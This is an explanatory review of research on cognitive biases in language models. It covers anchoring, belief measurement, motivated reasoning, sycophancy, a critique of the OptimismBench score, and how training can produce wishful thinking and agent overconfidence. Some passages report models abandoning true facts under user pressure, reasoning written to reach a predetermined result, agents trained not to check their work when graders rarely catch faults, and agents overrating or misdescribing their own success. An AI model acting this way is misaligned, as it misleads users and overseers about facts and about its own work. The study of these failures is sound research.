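Asking people for several estimates instead of one can improve their accuracy, because the errors partly cancel out. Jhang asked models for five estimates with weights and averaged them. This cut Qwen3-8B's anchoring index from 0.95 to 0.34, but raised the index for gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, from 0.04 to 0.20. In another test, the models learned that something had happened and then estimated its probability, which should have been 100 per cent. Giving five estimates moved gpt-oss-120b about 11 points further from 100 per cent and Sonnet 5.5 about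 4 points closer. A company would therefore have to test a prompt on the model it uses, and test for other biases as well as the one the prompt is meant to fix.

### Which biases are likely to last?

Stronger models and longer reasoning reduce biases most when the model can work out the answer from the information it has been given. The clearest case is neglect of base rates. Loss aversion and framing effects also seem to fade when a choice comes down to comparing average payoffs. Models can also become less likely to cling to a conclusion that has been overturned, but GPT-5-mini's results are a reason not to count on this. At least one reasoning model still prefers known odds to unknown ones. Anchoring is the human bias most likely to remain when a model must estimate something it can neither look up nor calculate. In business judgements, the framing effect may persist but run in the opposite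 direction.

Much of this evidence comes from models that are at least one generation old, and none of the three newer models that Jhang tested is its maker's strongest. A good test of today's best models would use quantities they can't already know and dozens of items for each bias. It would also compare each model with thinking on and off, and record how much thinking it did. It should include judgements that can't be made with a formula, since thinking has helped least with those.

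Tests should also cover agent tasks, because a model that shows little bias on a vignette may show more when it gathers its own evidence. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports anchoring effects of about 8 to 66 points in ten models that ran their own searches, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

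## Do models believe what they would like to be true?

A model that sticks to an overturned conclusion may only be repeating its last answer. But wishful thinking requires a wish that changes a belief, and it isn't obvious that a language model has wishes or beliefs.

### Can a model have a belief?

According to interpretationism, a school of philosophy, a system has a belief if treating it as a rational holder of that belief predicts its behaviour well enough, regardless of what goes on inside it. Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. If a model believes that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of kidney disease, that one number should predict the probability it reports, whether it recommends testing the patient, and which bets on the diagnosis it accepts.

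They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, games of Werewolf (in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf), and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Each case came with 16 separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision. Smolin and Wilder then estimated one hidden number for each case, z, which stands for the model's degree of belief. For decisions, they assumed that

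log-odds of acting = a + b × (log-odds of z)

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)). Each prompt has its own a and b, and b must be positive, so the model has to become likelier to act as z rises. Suppose a is 1.4 and b is 2 for the prompt about testing a patient. The model would then recommend the test 5 per cent of the time when z is 0.1 and 80 per cent of the time when z is 0.5.

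The test estimated z for new cases from some of a model's answers, then used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single question about probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so asking such a model how likely something is seems a fair way to measure its belief.

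Some prompts posed the same decision in different words. One instructed the model to act if the chance was above a third. Another described missing a case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and another offered a bet that wins two points or loses one. In each case, acting is the better choice if the chance is above a third. The wording changed how high the chance had to be before weaker models acted, but it hardly affected GPT-5.6 Terra. This fits the experiments with gambles, where framing had little effect on models that could calculate the answer.

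A model's belief can also depend on the conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out their reasoning about the same case several times. About half of the variation in the probabilities the models then gave came from differences in that reasoning. So it can make more sense to attribute a belief to one conversation than to the model as a whole.

None of this shows that models have wishes, because the prompts supplied all the payoffs. A model prone to wishful thinking could also have passed the test. If a larger prize made it judge an event more likely, the effect would have appeared in the formula as a greater willingness to act (a higher a), with z unchanged. To detect wishful thinking, researchers have to keep the evidence fixed and change only which outcome is welcome.

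### Wishes that come from the prompt

The easiest way to test this is to have the model play a character who wants something. In *Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models*, Yongsatianchot and Marsella (2025) told four models the chance of an outcome, for example 50 per cent according to 100 simulated trials, and then asked how likely the outcome was. The scenarios involved drawing balls from an urn, a hurricane, American football and Quidditch, the sport in the Harry Potter books. Some prompts gave the model no role, while others asked it to imagine being in the situation or to play a named person who would welcome or dread the outcome.

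In most combinations, the character's wishes made no clear difference. The clear exceptions were Claude Sonnet 3.7 on football and DeepSeek V3 on Quidditch, both only when the model played a named person. No model showed wishful thinking in the urn game, although people do in abstract games like it.

A second experiment used only the urn and added six models. This time some prompts told the model to consider human biases, let the character's emotions guide it, and feel "really hopeful about the outcome". Three of the ten models then showed clear wishful thinking.

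| Model and scenario | Chance stated in the prompt | Average answer if the outcome is very welcome | Average answer if it is very unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, Quidditch | 25% | 40% | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V3, Quidditch | 50% | 62.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V3, Quidditch | 75% | 82.5% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, football | 50% | 66.5% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, urn, hopeful | 50% | 61.5% | 38.5% |
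| Claude Opus 3, urn, hopeful | 50% | 65.7% | 35.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking, urn, hopeful | 50% | 52.5% | 45% |

DeepSeek V3 may have answered about the wrong team in the third row, where the figure is 26 per cent, because if an outcome has a 75 per cent chance, the opposite outcome has a 25 per cent chance. The number of simulated trials behind the stated chance, 100 or 10,000, also made no difference, though wishes should have more influence when there is less evidence.

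These results show that some models can portray a wishful person, which they could do without being wishful themselves. The models in the second experiment were largely following instructions, much as Tak and colleagues' model refused every gamble when told to be afraid. Three models told to be hopeful even gave a probability above 50 per cent to outcomes the character had no reason to care about.

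Political scientists usually give people motives in subtler ways. In one experiment, people read about a 2007 US energy law, and those who expected to have to justify their party loyalty moved towards their party's position. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the materials from this experiment and three similar ones, without assigning the models a character. The original studies had 8,558 participants.

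The models did not follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues used a rank correlation to check whether the conditions that raised people's support for a policy also raised the models' support. The models' average correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.42. Many models also declined to answer. Only three answered often enough to be compared with people in all four studies, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did not answer often enough in any of them.

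A Democrat who expects to justify her party loyalty thinks about a loyalty she already has. A model with no assigned character has no party, which may be another reason the cue did not produce the human pattern. But the pattern still did not appear when Pate and colleagues gave some models the demographic profiles of participants in one study. They contrast this with earlier work by Dash and colleagues, who found human-like motivated reasoning in models given traits such as a political affiliation or gender. The results may differ because of the tasks or the assigned characters.

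Playing a character can also change a model's answers when the character has no reason to prefer one answer over another. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that scores on reasoning problems were 33 per cent lower on average when the model played a physically disabled person than when it played an able-bodied one. The disabled character had no reason to want wrong answers, so a stereotype is a better explanation than a motive. Likewise, a model playing a Republican may give the answers it associates with Republicans, without any wish affecting its reasoning.

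### Biases towards what the model has already chosen

Models can look optimistic without playing a character. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had an early version of Claude play slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. They described its choices with a standard formula for learning from rewards:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (payout − old estimate)

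The learning rate α is how far a payout moves the estimate. Claude's was 0.87 for payouts that were better than expected and 0.10 for payouts that were worse. If Claude expected 25 cents from a machine, a win would raise the estimate to about 47 cents, but a loss would lower it only to 22.5 cents. People also learn more from good results in this game, but the difference is smaller.

Optimism doesn't explain everything Claude did. In another version, the prompt also gave the payout Claude would have received from the machine it didn't choose. Claude learned more from that machine's losses than from its wins, as if looking for confirmation that it had chosen well. When the prompt described someone else choosing, Claude learned roughly as much from good results as from bad ones. People show both patterns too.

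This may not be a mistake, because when Schubert and colleagues trained simple artificial agents to earn as much as possible in these games, the agents developed the same habits. The researchers also inferred Claude's beliefs about the machines from its choices, not from anything it stated. A model that often repeated its last choice after a loss would also seem to learn little from losing.

People who argue for a position often move towards it afterwards, particularly if they feel they chose to argue for it. The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which acting against one's views causes discomfort and changing them relieves it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o for this effect. They had it write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, then told it to ignore the essay and rate him. In some prompts, they assigned the essay's position.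 In others, they told GPT-4o that it could choose freely but that one type of essay would be more useful.

GPT-4o's ratings moved towards whatever it had written. When the prompt demanded a favourable essay, ratings were 0.95 standard deviations higher than after an essay on an unrelated subject, and when GPT-4o had a "choice" about writing it, they were 1.24 higher. A critical essay lowered them by 0.81 and 1.09 respectively. The effect of choice makes the result look like dissonance, but choice made the shifts only about a third larger. Most of the change happened without any choice, which is unusual in people. Lehr and colleagues accept that there may be a second cause, since text that praises someone makes further praise more likely to follow.

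Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first experiment but had the user supply the essay in some sessions. The ratings still shifted, even though GPT-4o had no essay of its own to justify. This is good evidence that most of the shift can occur without dissonance. However, they did not repeat the comparison between choosing and obeying. They attribute that part of the result to wording, since small changes in wording often affect models and an offer of free choice is one such change. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues say that they claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, and that new data invalidate the criticism.

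Another experiment suggests that a model can treat an answer differently depending on who it is told wrote it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), a model was more likely to keep its earlier answer when the prompt showed that answer. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to a different model: it then changed its answer 33 per cent of the time when the earlier one was visible and 31 per cent when it was hidden. This is evidence against the idea that a model treats all earlier text alike, although the label is also text in the prompt.

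In the slot machine games, the essays and this last experiment, models leaned towards something they had already chosen or written. That differs from believing what they would like to be true, because GPT-4o could rate Putin more highly after praising him without wanting him to be a good leader.

### Are models too hopeful about AI?

AI is a natural subject for testing whether models favour their own interests. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tend to recommend AI and overestimate salaries in AI jobs. It also cites a survey in which models were more positive than people about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can.

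But models could overestimate the salaries because they learned from the enthusiastic articles about AI that are common on the web, rather than out of self-interest. If they overestimated pay in other fashionable fields by as much, that would support this explanation. A general loyalty to AI also fits poorly with the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, which reports that models judged identical texts differently depending on the supposed author, and generally trusted people more than other AIs.

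### Believing what the user wants

In sycophancy, the wish involved is clearly the user's. Yongsatianchot and Marsella count sycophancy as a form of motivated reasoning. Training probably encourages it, since human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that training can also lead a model to produce reasoning that looks genuine but is written to reach a predetermined result.

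Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tried to talk models out of five facts, including that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They appealed to friendship or argued that a model can't really know anything, but offered no evidence against the facts. In one conversation, they got the model to agree that it and the user were partners who needed shared beliefs, then asked it to deny evolution for the sake of the partnership.

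Some of the first eight models, available in October 2025, ended up stating that the Earth is flat or that Barcelona is the capital of Spain. Their eight successors, from February 2026, often held out longer and resisted some arguments that had worked before, but did not always keep to the facts. Sokol and colleagues were looking for conversations that would get models to state falsehoods, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

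The models gave up well-supported claims under pressure that should have had no effect on them. People usually make the opposite error. They defend their most important beliefs with rationalisations, which is a kind of motivated reasoning.

It is hard to tell whether the model's belief changes or only its words. Smolin and Wilder's approach suggests a test. After a model has agreed that the Earth is flat, researchers could ask it to plan a long flight or bet on the result of a measurement. If it still assumed a round Earth, the user's wish would have changed only what the model said. If the plan and the bet changed too, the wish would also have changed the belief that guides the model's decisions. Sokol and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish the two because it recorded only what models said.

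### The trouble with OptimismBench

The broadest claim about optimism comes from Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam or a clothing shop starting to sell online. They asked models for the chance of success and, separately, for the chance of failure. The score, in percentage points, is

score = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

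Fourteen of the 16 models had positive average scores, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash, and Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic. They call the other two, Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), pessimistic.

The score does not measure optimism, because swapping the answers for success and failure leaves it unchanged. A model that puts success at 80 per cent and failure at 20 scores 0, even if 80 is unrealistically high, and so does one that puts success at 20 and failure at 80. A model that rates both outcomes equally likely, at 60 per cent each, scores +20. So does a pessimistic one that puts success at 30 and failure at 90.

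Cho and Koshiyama's own examples show the problem. GPT-5.4 gave the student a 72 per cent chance of passing and a 20 per cent chance of failing. Those answers score −8, which counts as pessimistic. The imaginary start-up that opens their paper has a 70 per cent chance of success and a 15 per cent chance of failure, which would score −15.

Looking at success and failure separately is more informative. The paper reports them for six models, from a smaller set of runs, as distances from 50 per cent. Adding the 50 back gives these averages (the scores differ slightly from the sums because of rounding):

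| Model | Success | Failure | Score | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Five of these models are classed as optimistic, but three of them rated failure as more likely than success, and the other two favoured success by less than 3 points. Two of the five, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, leaned further towards failure than Sonnet 4.6, which is classed as pessimistic. The last column doesn't show whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic either, because the scenarios are invented and nobody knows how often such students pass or such shops make a profit.

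A positive score does show that a model is inconsistent, since the chances of an outcome and its opposite should add up to 100 per cent. Models may be raising their estimate of whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama give a similar explanation for GPT-5.4-mini's score, which they attribute to inflating both answers, but they still classify the model as optimistic. The inconsistency disappeared when a scenario stated the odds, as one would expect if the model only had to repeat them.

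The formula causes the same problem in a smaller test of recommendations. Models rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they would recommend acting, and then not acting. Llama 3.3's two ratings added up to about 30, so on average it recommended neither course strongly. This gave it a score of −69.6, which Cho and Koshiyama interpret as caution, but a cautious model that rated acting 10 and not acting 90 would score 0.

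Cho and Koshiyama also compared models before and after post-training. The score fell in all five pairs of Qwen models and rose in all four pairs of Llama models. This is evidence that post-training affects how consistent a model's probabilities are, but it does not show that it makes a model hopeful or gloomy.

### Does a model have wishes of its own?

These experiments don't establish that a model's own wish has ever changed its belief. The strongest hints are Claude's preference for results that confirmed its choice and the effect of free choice on GPT-4o, but both come from older models and can be explained without a wish. OptimismBench adds no evidence, because its prompt described models as outside observers of other people's affairs, so even a model that clearly overrated the student's chances would have had no personal reason to do so.

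The lack of evidence is also a weak reason to rule out such wishes, because most of the experiments gave models nothing to want or told them what to want. A better test would first offer a model many choices to infer what it prefers when no character or instruction determines its preference, as Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs from many answers. The test would then present the same evidence twice, changing only whether the preferred outcome depends on it. A wishful model would rate that outcome as more likely and change its bets to match.

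Even then, the result could have an explanation that doesn't involve motivation, such as good outcomes being common in the model's training text. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the shift disappears when the same outcome benefits someone else. A model most plausibly "wants" to succeed at its own task, because training rewards it for succeeding, or at least for appearing to.

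## How could training produce wishful thinking?

Nobody has clearly shown that a model believes something because it wants it to be true, but training could plausibly produce something like this in two ways. A reward meant to improve a model's actions could also change its beliefs. Or a model that learns from successful attempts could come to expect success. Other parts of training work against both effects.

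### When reward changes beliefs

Reinforcement learning makes whatever led to a good result more likely and whatever led to a bad one less likely. In *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*, Scott Alexander suggests that people's motivated reasoning comes from applying this rule to the wrong processes in the brain. If a lion mauls you on a trip to lion country, you should become less inclined to plan such trips. But just seeing a lion is also unpleasant. If the brain's visual system learned from reward in the same way, it would learn not to recognise lions, and you wouldn't notice the next one before it attacked. So pleasure and pain should train the parts of the brain that choose actions, but not the parts that work out what is there.

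Some behaviour falls between the two. If you glimpse a yellowish shape, you have to turn your head to find out whether it is a lion. Turning your head is an action, but you do it to learn a fact, which may be unpleasant. People who suspect that they are behind on their taxes also have to choose whether to open the file, and many don't. Alexander speculates that the brain handles such unfamiliar problems partly with machinery that learns from reward. If reward controlled the process completely, people could train themselves to believe that their taxes were done, but even a small influence would be enough to teach them not to look.

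*Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains motivated reasoning as a conflict between two planners in the same mind. Someone playing a computer game at ten in the evening knows it is bedtime, but decides that this turn is a bad place to stop. According to the post, an older, short-sighted planner tries out thoughts until one satisfies a newer planner that looks further ahead. The player has nobody else to deceive, so the post rejects the theory that people deceive themselves mainly to deceive others. One reader objects that the account doesn't explain gamblers who overrate their next lottery ticket, because the belief brings them no obvious short-term reward.

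The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies there that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation. In his view, the brain plans by searching for thoughts that seem good, and in doing so it will also discover that it can avoid a bad thought by not thinking it. Another reader adds that the brain corrects its guess about how good a belief is only when events prove the belief wrong, which rarely happens on complicated questions.

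These are hypotheses about the brain that rest mostly on everyday examples. For a machine, they suggest looking for a learning signal that depends on how well things turned out and can also change how the machine represents the facts.

### Does a language model's training work like this?

Pretraining mostly doesn't produce wishful thinking, because it rewards accurate prediction and gives no extra credit for good news. A model that expected every medical case report to end in recovery would score badly. The part of the brain that spots lions is similarly rewarded for being accurate, even when the news is bad. However, the model learns to predict what people wrote, including their wishful thinking.

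Reinforcement learning is a closer match. It can adjust the weights that store a model's knowledge, not only those that determine its actions. A reasoning model's written thoughts are outputs too, so training reinforces the ones that tend to come before a reward. If "the tests will probably pass" often comes before a reward, the model may write it more often, whether or not it has grounds to. A coding agent can check that prediction by running the tests.

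There is still a reasonable case that language models should have less motivated reasoning than people. In Byrnes's account, people select thoughts partly by how good they seem at the time. A language model produces the text that its training made likely, and it has no obvious pride to protect or shame to avoid. On this view, it would pick up only traces of motivated reasoning from human writing, along with sycophancy from its raters' feedback. A developer can also program an agent to look for contrary evidence before each important decision, which few people do consistently.

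But reward can train a habit into a model even if the model doesn't estimate reward while it works. The programmed check may not last either. If looking for contrary evidence lowers an agent's reward, further training will teach the agent to look less thoroughly. The case is therefore strongest for agents that learn mainly by prediction, and it weakens as developers use more reinforcement learning on whole tasks.

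### Predicting actions, given success

The second route starts with records of many attempts at a task. A developer keeps the successful ones, trains a model to predict the actions in them, and has the model act on its predictions. Russo (2026) points out in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that this method is now a core part of post-training for language models, where the model writes several answers and the developer trains it further on the best.

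Bayes' rule gives the probability that the model will choose each action:

p(action | success) = p(action) × p(success | action) / p(success)

Suppose people chose between two actions, A and B, in the original attempts.

| Action | How often people chose it | How often it succeeded | Share of all attempts that used it and succeeded | Share of the successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | 12% | One third |
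| B | 80% | 30% | 24% | Two thirds |

People succeeded in 36 per cent of attempts overall. The model picks A a third of the time, so it succeeds in ⅓ × 60 + ⅔ × 30 = 40 per cent, slightly more than people did. Always picking A would give 60 per cent.

Now suppose the model also learns to predict outcomes from the same records. Every attempt in them succeeded, so it learns that both A and B always work. It then predicts success with certainty when its true chance of success is 40 per cent. A wishful thinker would make the same forecast, although nothing in the model's calculation represents a wish.

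Repeating the process improves the model's actions. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under fairly general conditions, the process converges on the best strategy that uses only actions the starting model sometimes takes. In the example, A succeeds twice as often as B, so each round doubles the odds of choosing A. After four rounds, the model picks A 80 per cent of the time and succeeds 54 per cent of the time, but a forecast learned only from the successes would still put its chance of success at 100 per cent.

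Progress can be very slow when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, one action succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and the other 50.5 per cent. If a model starts by choosing each equally often, its success rate rises from 50 to 50.005 per cent in one round.

### Luck mistaken for skill

Selecting for success also selects for good luck. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) works out what happens when an agent plans by assuming success and inferring everything else from that. The agent values an action as

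value = immediate reward + ln(average of e^(value of what follows))

Suppose a risky plan has a 10 per cent chance of yielding 10 and otherwise yields nothing. It is worth 1 on average, but the formula gives it a value of ln(0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9), or about 7.7, so the agent prefers it to a guaranteed 5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that such an agent acts as if it could influence how the world responds. The remedy is to let the assumption of success change the agent's choices but not the probabilities of the world's responses.

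One reply to *Why Motivated Reasoning?* suggests that people make the same mistake. Someone who wants to stay up late and be fresh tomorrow should change one of the two plans, but instead lowers their estimate of how tired a late night will make them. If that is right, the two routes are closely related, since in both a preferred outcome alters a belief when it should alter only a choice.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, demonstrated the problem in small Decision Transformers, models trained to take a target score and predict the next action of a player who reached it. In one game, a safe action always scores 1. A gamble scores 1 half the time, but otherwise loses so much that it averages −2.5. The training data came from random play. A third of the attempts that scored 1 used the gamble, so a model given a target of 1 gambles a third of the time and averages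 −0.17. More data does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

This is consistent with Russo's proof that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate. If success means earning 1, the gambling model succeeds five times in six, up from half the time under random play. But this definition doesn't account for how much the model loses when it fails. Russo warns that training on results above a threshold can work against the true aim in this way.

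Paster and colleagues also used a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The Decision Transformer won at most 57 per cent of games. A version whose target was the average result of similar play, which evens out good and bad luck, won 81 per cent. The ordinary Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million frames of play than with a twentieth as many.

A chatbot that only writes text avoids this problem. As Russo notes, adding a word to a text always has the same result, so training has no lucky results to select for. An agent that searches the web, negotiates or waits for other people's replies can still have the problem, because the same action can lead to different results.

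### Evidence that a model makes for itself

A model that learns from people who knew more than it does can become overconfident, even if no one selects for success. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results, but the records leave out what the expert knew.

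The model correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When it has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, reads its own choice as it would read the expert's, and predicts a prize with certainty. In symbols,

p(prize | the expert opened box 1) = 1, but p(prize | do(open box 1)) = ½

The "do" marks an action that the model chose itself, without access to what the expert knows, so the action is not evidence about where the prize is.

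The error can even make a model more confident in a choice after it fails. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, one of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the model tries machine 3 first and wins nothing. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine, so the model's probability that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20 to about 8 per cent. But if the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it also counts that choice as evidence, because the expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 if it is the best. Together, the choice and the loss double the odds, and the probability rises to 33 per cent.

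Ortega and colleagues tested each method in three runs of 20 rounds. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it mostly repeated a bad machine in two of the three runs. When it learned only from the payouts, it was mostly choosing the best machine by the end of all three runs. These six runs only illustrate the calculation, which doesn't depend on them.

Language models learn from writers who usually had reasons for what they wrote, so their own guesses could mislead them in the same way. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the text the model is continuing. People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model carries on as if Maxwell were the author. GPT-4o's higher ratings of Vladimir Putin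 after it wrote a favourable essay about him might have a similar cause.

The same kind of training can also make a model too cautious. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with hearts wins half the time, and anything else loses. Random players who start with diamonds win only a quarter of the time, because most of them choose hearts later. A model that predicts winners' choices therefore starts with hearts two thirds of the time. But if it started with diamonds, it would always win, because every winner who started with diamonds kept choosing them. Its first choice is too cautious because it reflects later mistakes that the random players made and the model would not.

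### What pushes the other way

Training also punishes false beliefs. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If a model succeeds 40 per cent of the time and forecasts success with probability q, its average penalty is

−0.4 × ln(q) − 0.6 × ln(1 − q)

If a model succeeds in 40 per cent of its attempts, a forecast of 40 per cent gives an average log loss of 0.67, while a forecast of 99 per cent gives 2.77. Training a model to predict the results of its own attempts, including failures, therefore strongly discourages wishful thinking.

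Training penalizes a model only for errors on its training data. If the records include only successes, a model that always forecasts success is never penalized. In the example with the boxes, the model predicts the expert's results perfectly, so it isn't penalized for the mistake it will make when it acts alone.

Training a model on its own attempts can correct wishful thinking. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on a game in which a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches. Ten settings were the same in every game, and five varied. The experts in the training data knew all 15 settings, so the model learned to expect the lock to open once it had set the five that varied, even though it could only guess them. Further training on its own games, with its failures labelled as such, cut the measure of this delusion from 1.39 to 0.18, where 0 is a correct forecast. Its accuracy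 at the game barely changed, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers also trains a model on its own attempts, which should reduce errors of this kind. But the reward depends on what the model does, so a false belief that leaves its actions unchanged does not lower the reward. For example, an agent that always chooses A gets the same reward whether it expects to succeed 60 per cent of the time or every time. Reward can even favour lopsided learning, as it did for the simple agents that Schubert and colleagues trained on slot machines.

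The correction is weakest where feedback is slow or unclear. Take an agent whose work is faulty 30 per cent of the time. It can check and repair its work at a cost of 5 per cent of the reward, and it loses the whole reward if the grader finds a fault. If the grader finds a share d of the faults, checking pays when

0.3 × d > 0.05

or when the grader finds more than about one fault in six. Automatic tests for a simple program may find nearly all of them, so training teaches the agent to check. A person who skims a long market analysis might find one in ten, and then training teaches the agent not to look, much as a small influence of reward could keep someone from opening a tax file. Rewards for merely appearing to succeed make this worse. For a business strategy, the real result may arrive years after the training has finished.

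### From small systems to language agents

The evidence for these effects is much stronger in theory and in small systems than in deployed models.

| Effect | Mathematical derivation | Small trained systems | Deployed language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward changes beliefs | None, only an informal argument | Lopsided learning in slot-machine agents | Sycophancy, where the wish is the user's |
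| Selecting for success hides the role of luck | Yes | Yes, in simple games | No direct test |
| A model treats its own actions as evidence | Yes | Yes, in the padlock game | Suggestive results, such as GPT-4o's essays |

The closest test on language agents is *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026). Chen and Chen studied agents that imagine the result of each possible action before choosing one. The setting was a simulated household described in text, where an agent might have to find a mug and heat it. They gave three open models 1,590 decisions, each with four options, one of which was impossible at that moment. The small Llama-3.1-8B described 86 per cent of the impossible actions as having worked. Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, did so for 25 and 27 per cent.

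These errors can change what an agent does. In one case, Llama was already at a bin that held the CD it needed, and it correctly rated taking the CD as the best action, at 7.34 out of 9. It then predicted what would happen if it went to the bin. The true result would have been "Nothing happens", but Llama described arriving and finding the CD. Its rating for this useless move rose from 6.82 to 7.47, making it Llama's first choice.

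Chen and Chen describe this as narrating the outcome the agent hopes for. A simpler explanation is that Llama assumes actions work, whether or not they help. It described every move to its current location as an arrival, and 95 per cent of its attempts to put down something it wasn't holding as successes. Stories and instructions usually describe actions that work, so a model could learn this assumption from ordinary text. To find evidence of a wish, researchers would have to compare how the model describes impossible actions that would help the agent with how it describes ones that would set it back.

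Even inaccurate imagining can be useful. Imagining raised Qwen's success rate on whole tasks from 81.3 to 90.3 per cent, although two thirds of the objects Qwen looked for where it had imagined them weren't there. Notes that only reminded Qwen of what it had already seen gave most of the same benefit, so imagining probably helped mainly by reminding it of relevant things at the right moment.

On single decisions, a model's own imagined results made almost no difference to its accuracy, while true results raised it by 8 to 11 percentage points. Llama's accuracy rose by 5 points when it was given Qwen's imagined results, but Llama's optimistic descriptions lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.3 points and Gemma's by 2.5.

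## Do agents know how well they are doing?

In Chen and Chen's simulated household, Llama described impossible actions as having worked. A model that does this could easily be wrong about how its whole task is going. An agent may misjudge how well it did, or judge correctly and then misreport it. The final message can look the same in both cases, but more careful checking corrects only the misjudgement.

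### Forecasting success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three models for their chances of success on 100 programming tasks. Each task required changing existing software, usually in several files, and tests showed whether the change worked. A second copy of the same model made the estimates. Before the work started, this copy could read the software but not run it. During the work it saw the steps so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished change.

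| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter of the way | Three quarters of the way | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

(Some of these averages come from adding the reported overconfidence to the actual success rate, so they may be a point out.)

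Forecasts of success fell during the work, then rose sharply when the second copy reviewed the finished change. In one task, the forecast beforehand was 45 per cent, because the agent would have to know the exact name of a browser setting without looking it up. The reviewer thought the change looked plausible and put its chance of success at 82 per cent, but it failed. The drop in confidence during the work was no better a guide to the outcome. Claude's forecasts fell by an average of 46 points in attempts that succeeded and 38 points in attempts that failed.

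Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave better calibration than the other forecasts made before or after the work. A common measure sorts forecasts into groups with similar confidence and calculates

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of forecasts in the group × gap between average confidence and actual success)

Suppose an agent estimates a 90 per cent chance of success on half its tasks and 60 per cent on the rest, but succeeds on 30 and 20 per cent of them respectively. Its error, the average gap between estimated and actual success rates, is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Looking for bugs cut this error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

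An agent's calibration error can fall without its judgement improving. An agent that gave every task a 35 per cent chance of success and succeeded on 35 per cent of them would have no calibration error, but its forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which changes to trust. Looking for bugs lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by 11 percentage points for changes that worked and 12 for changes that failed, so it barely helped tell them apart. The other two models lowered their forecasts more for changes that failed than for those that worked, which suggests that they found some real bugs, but with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

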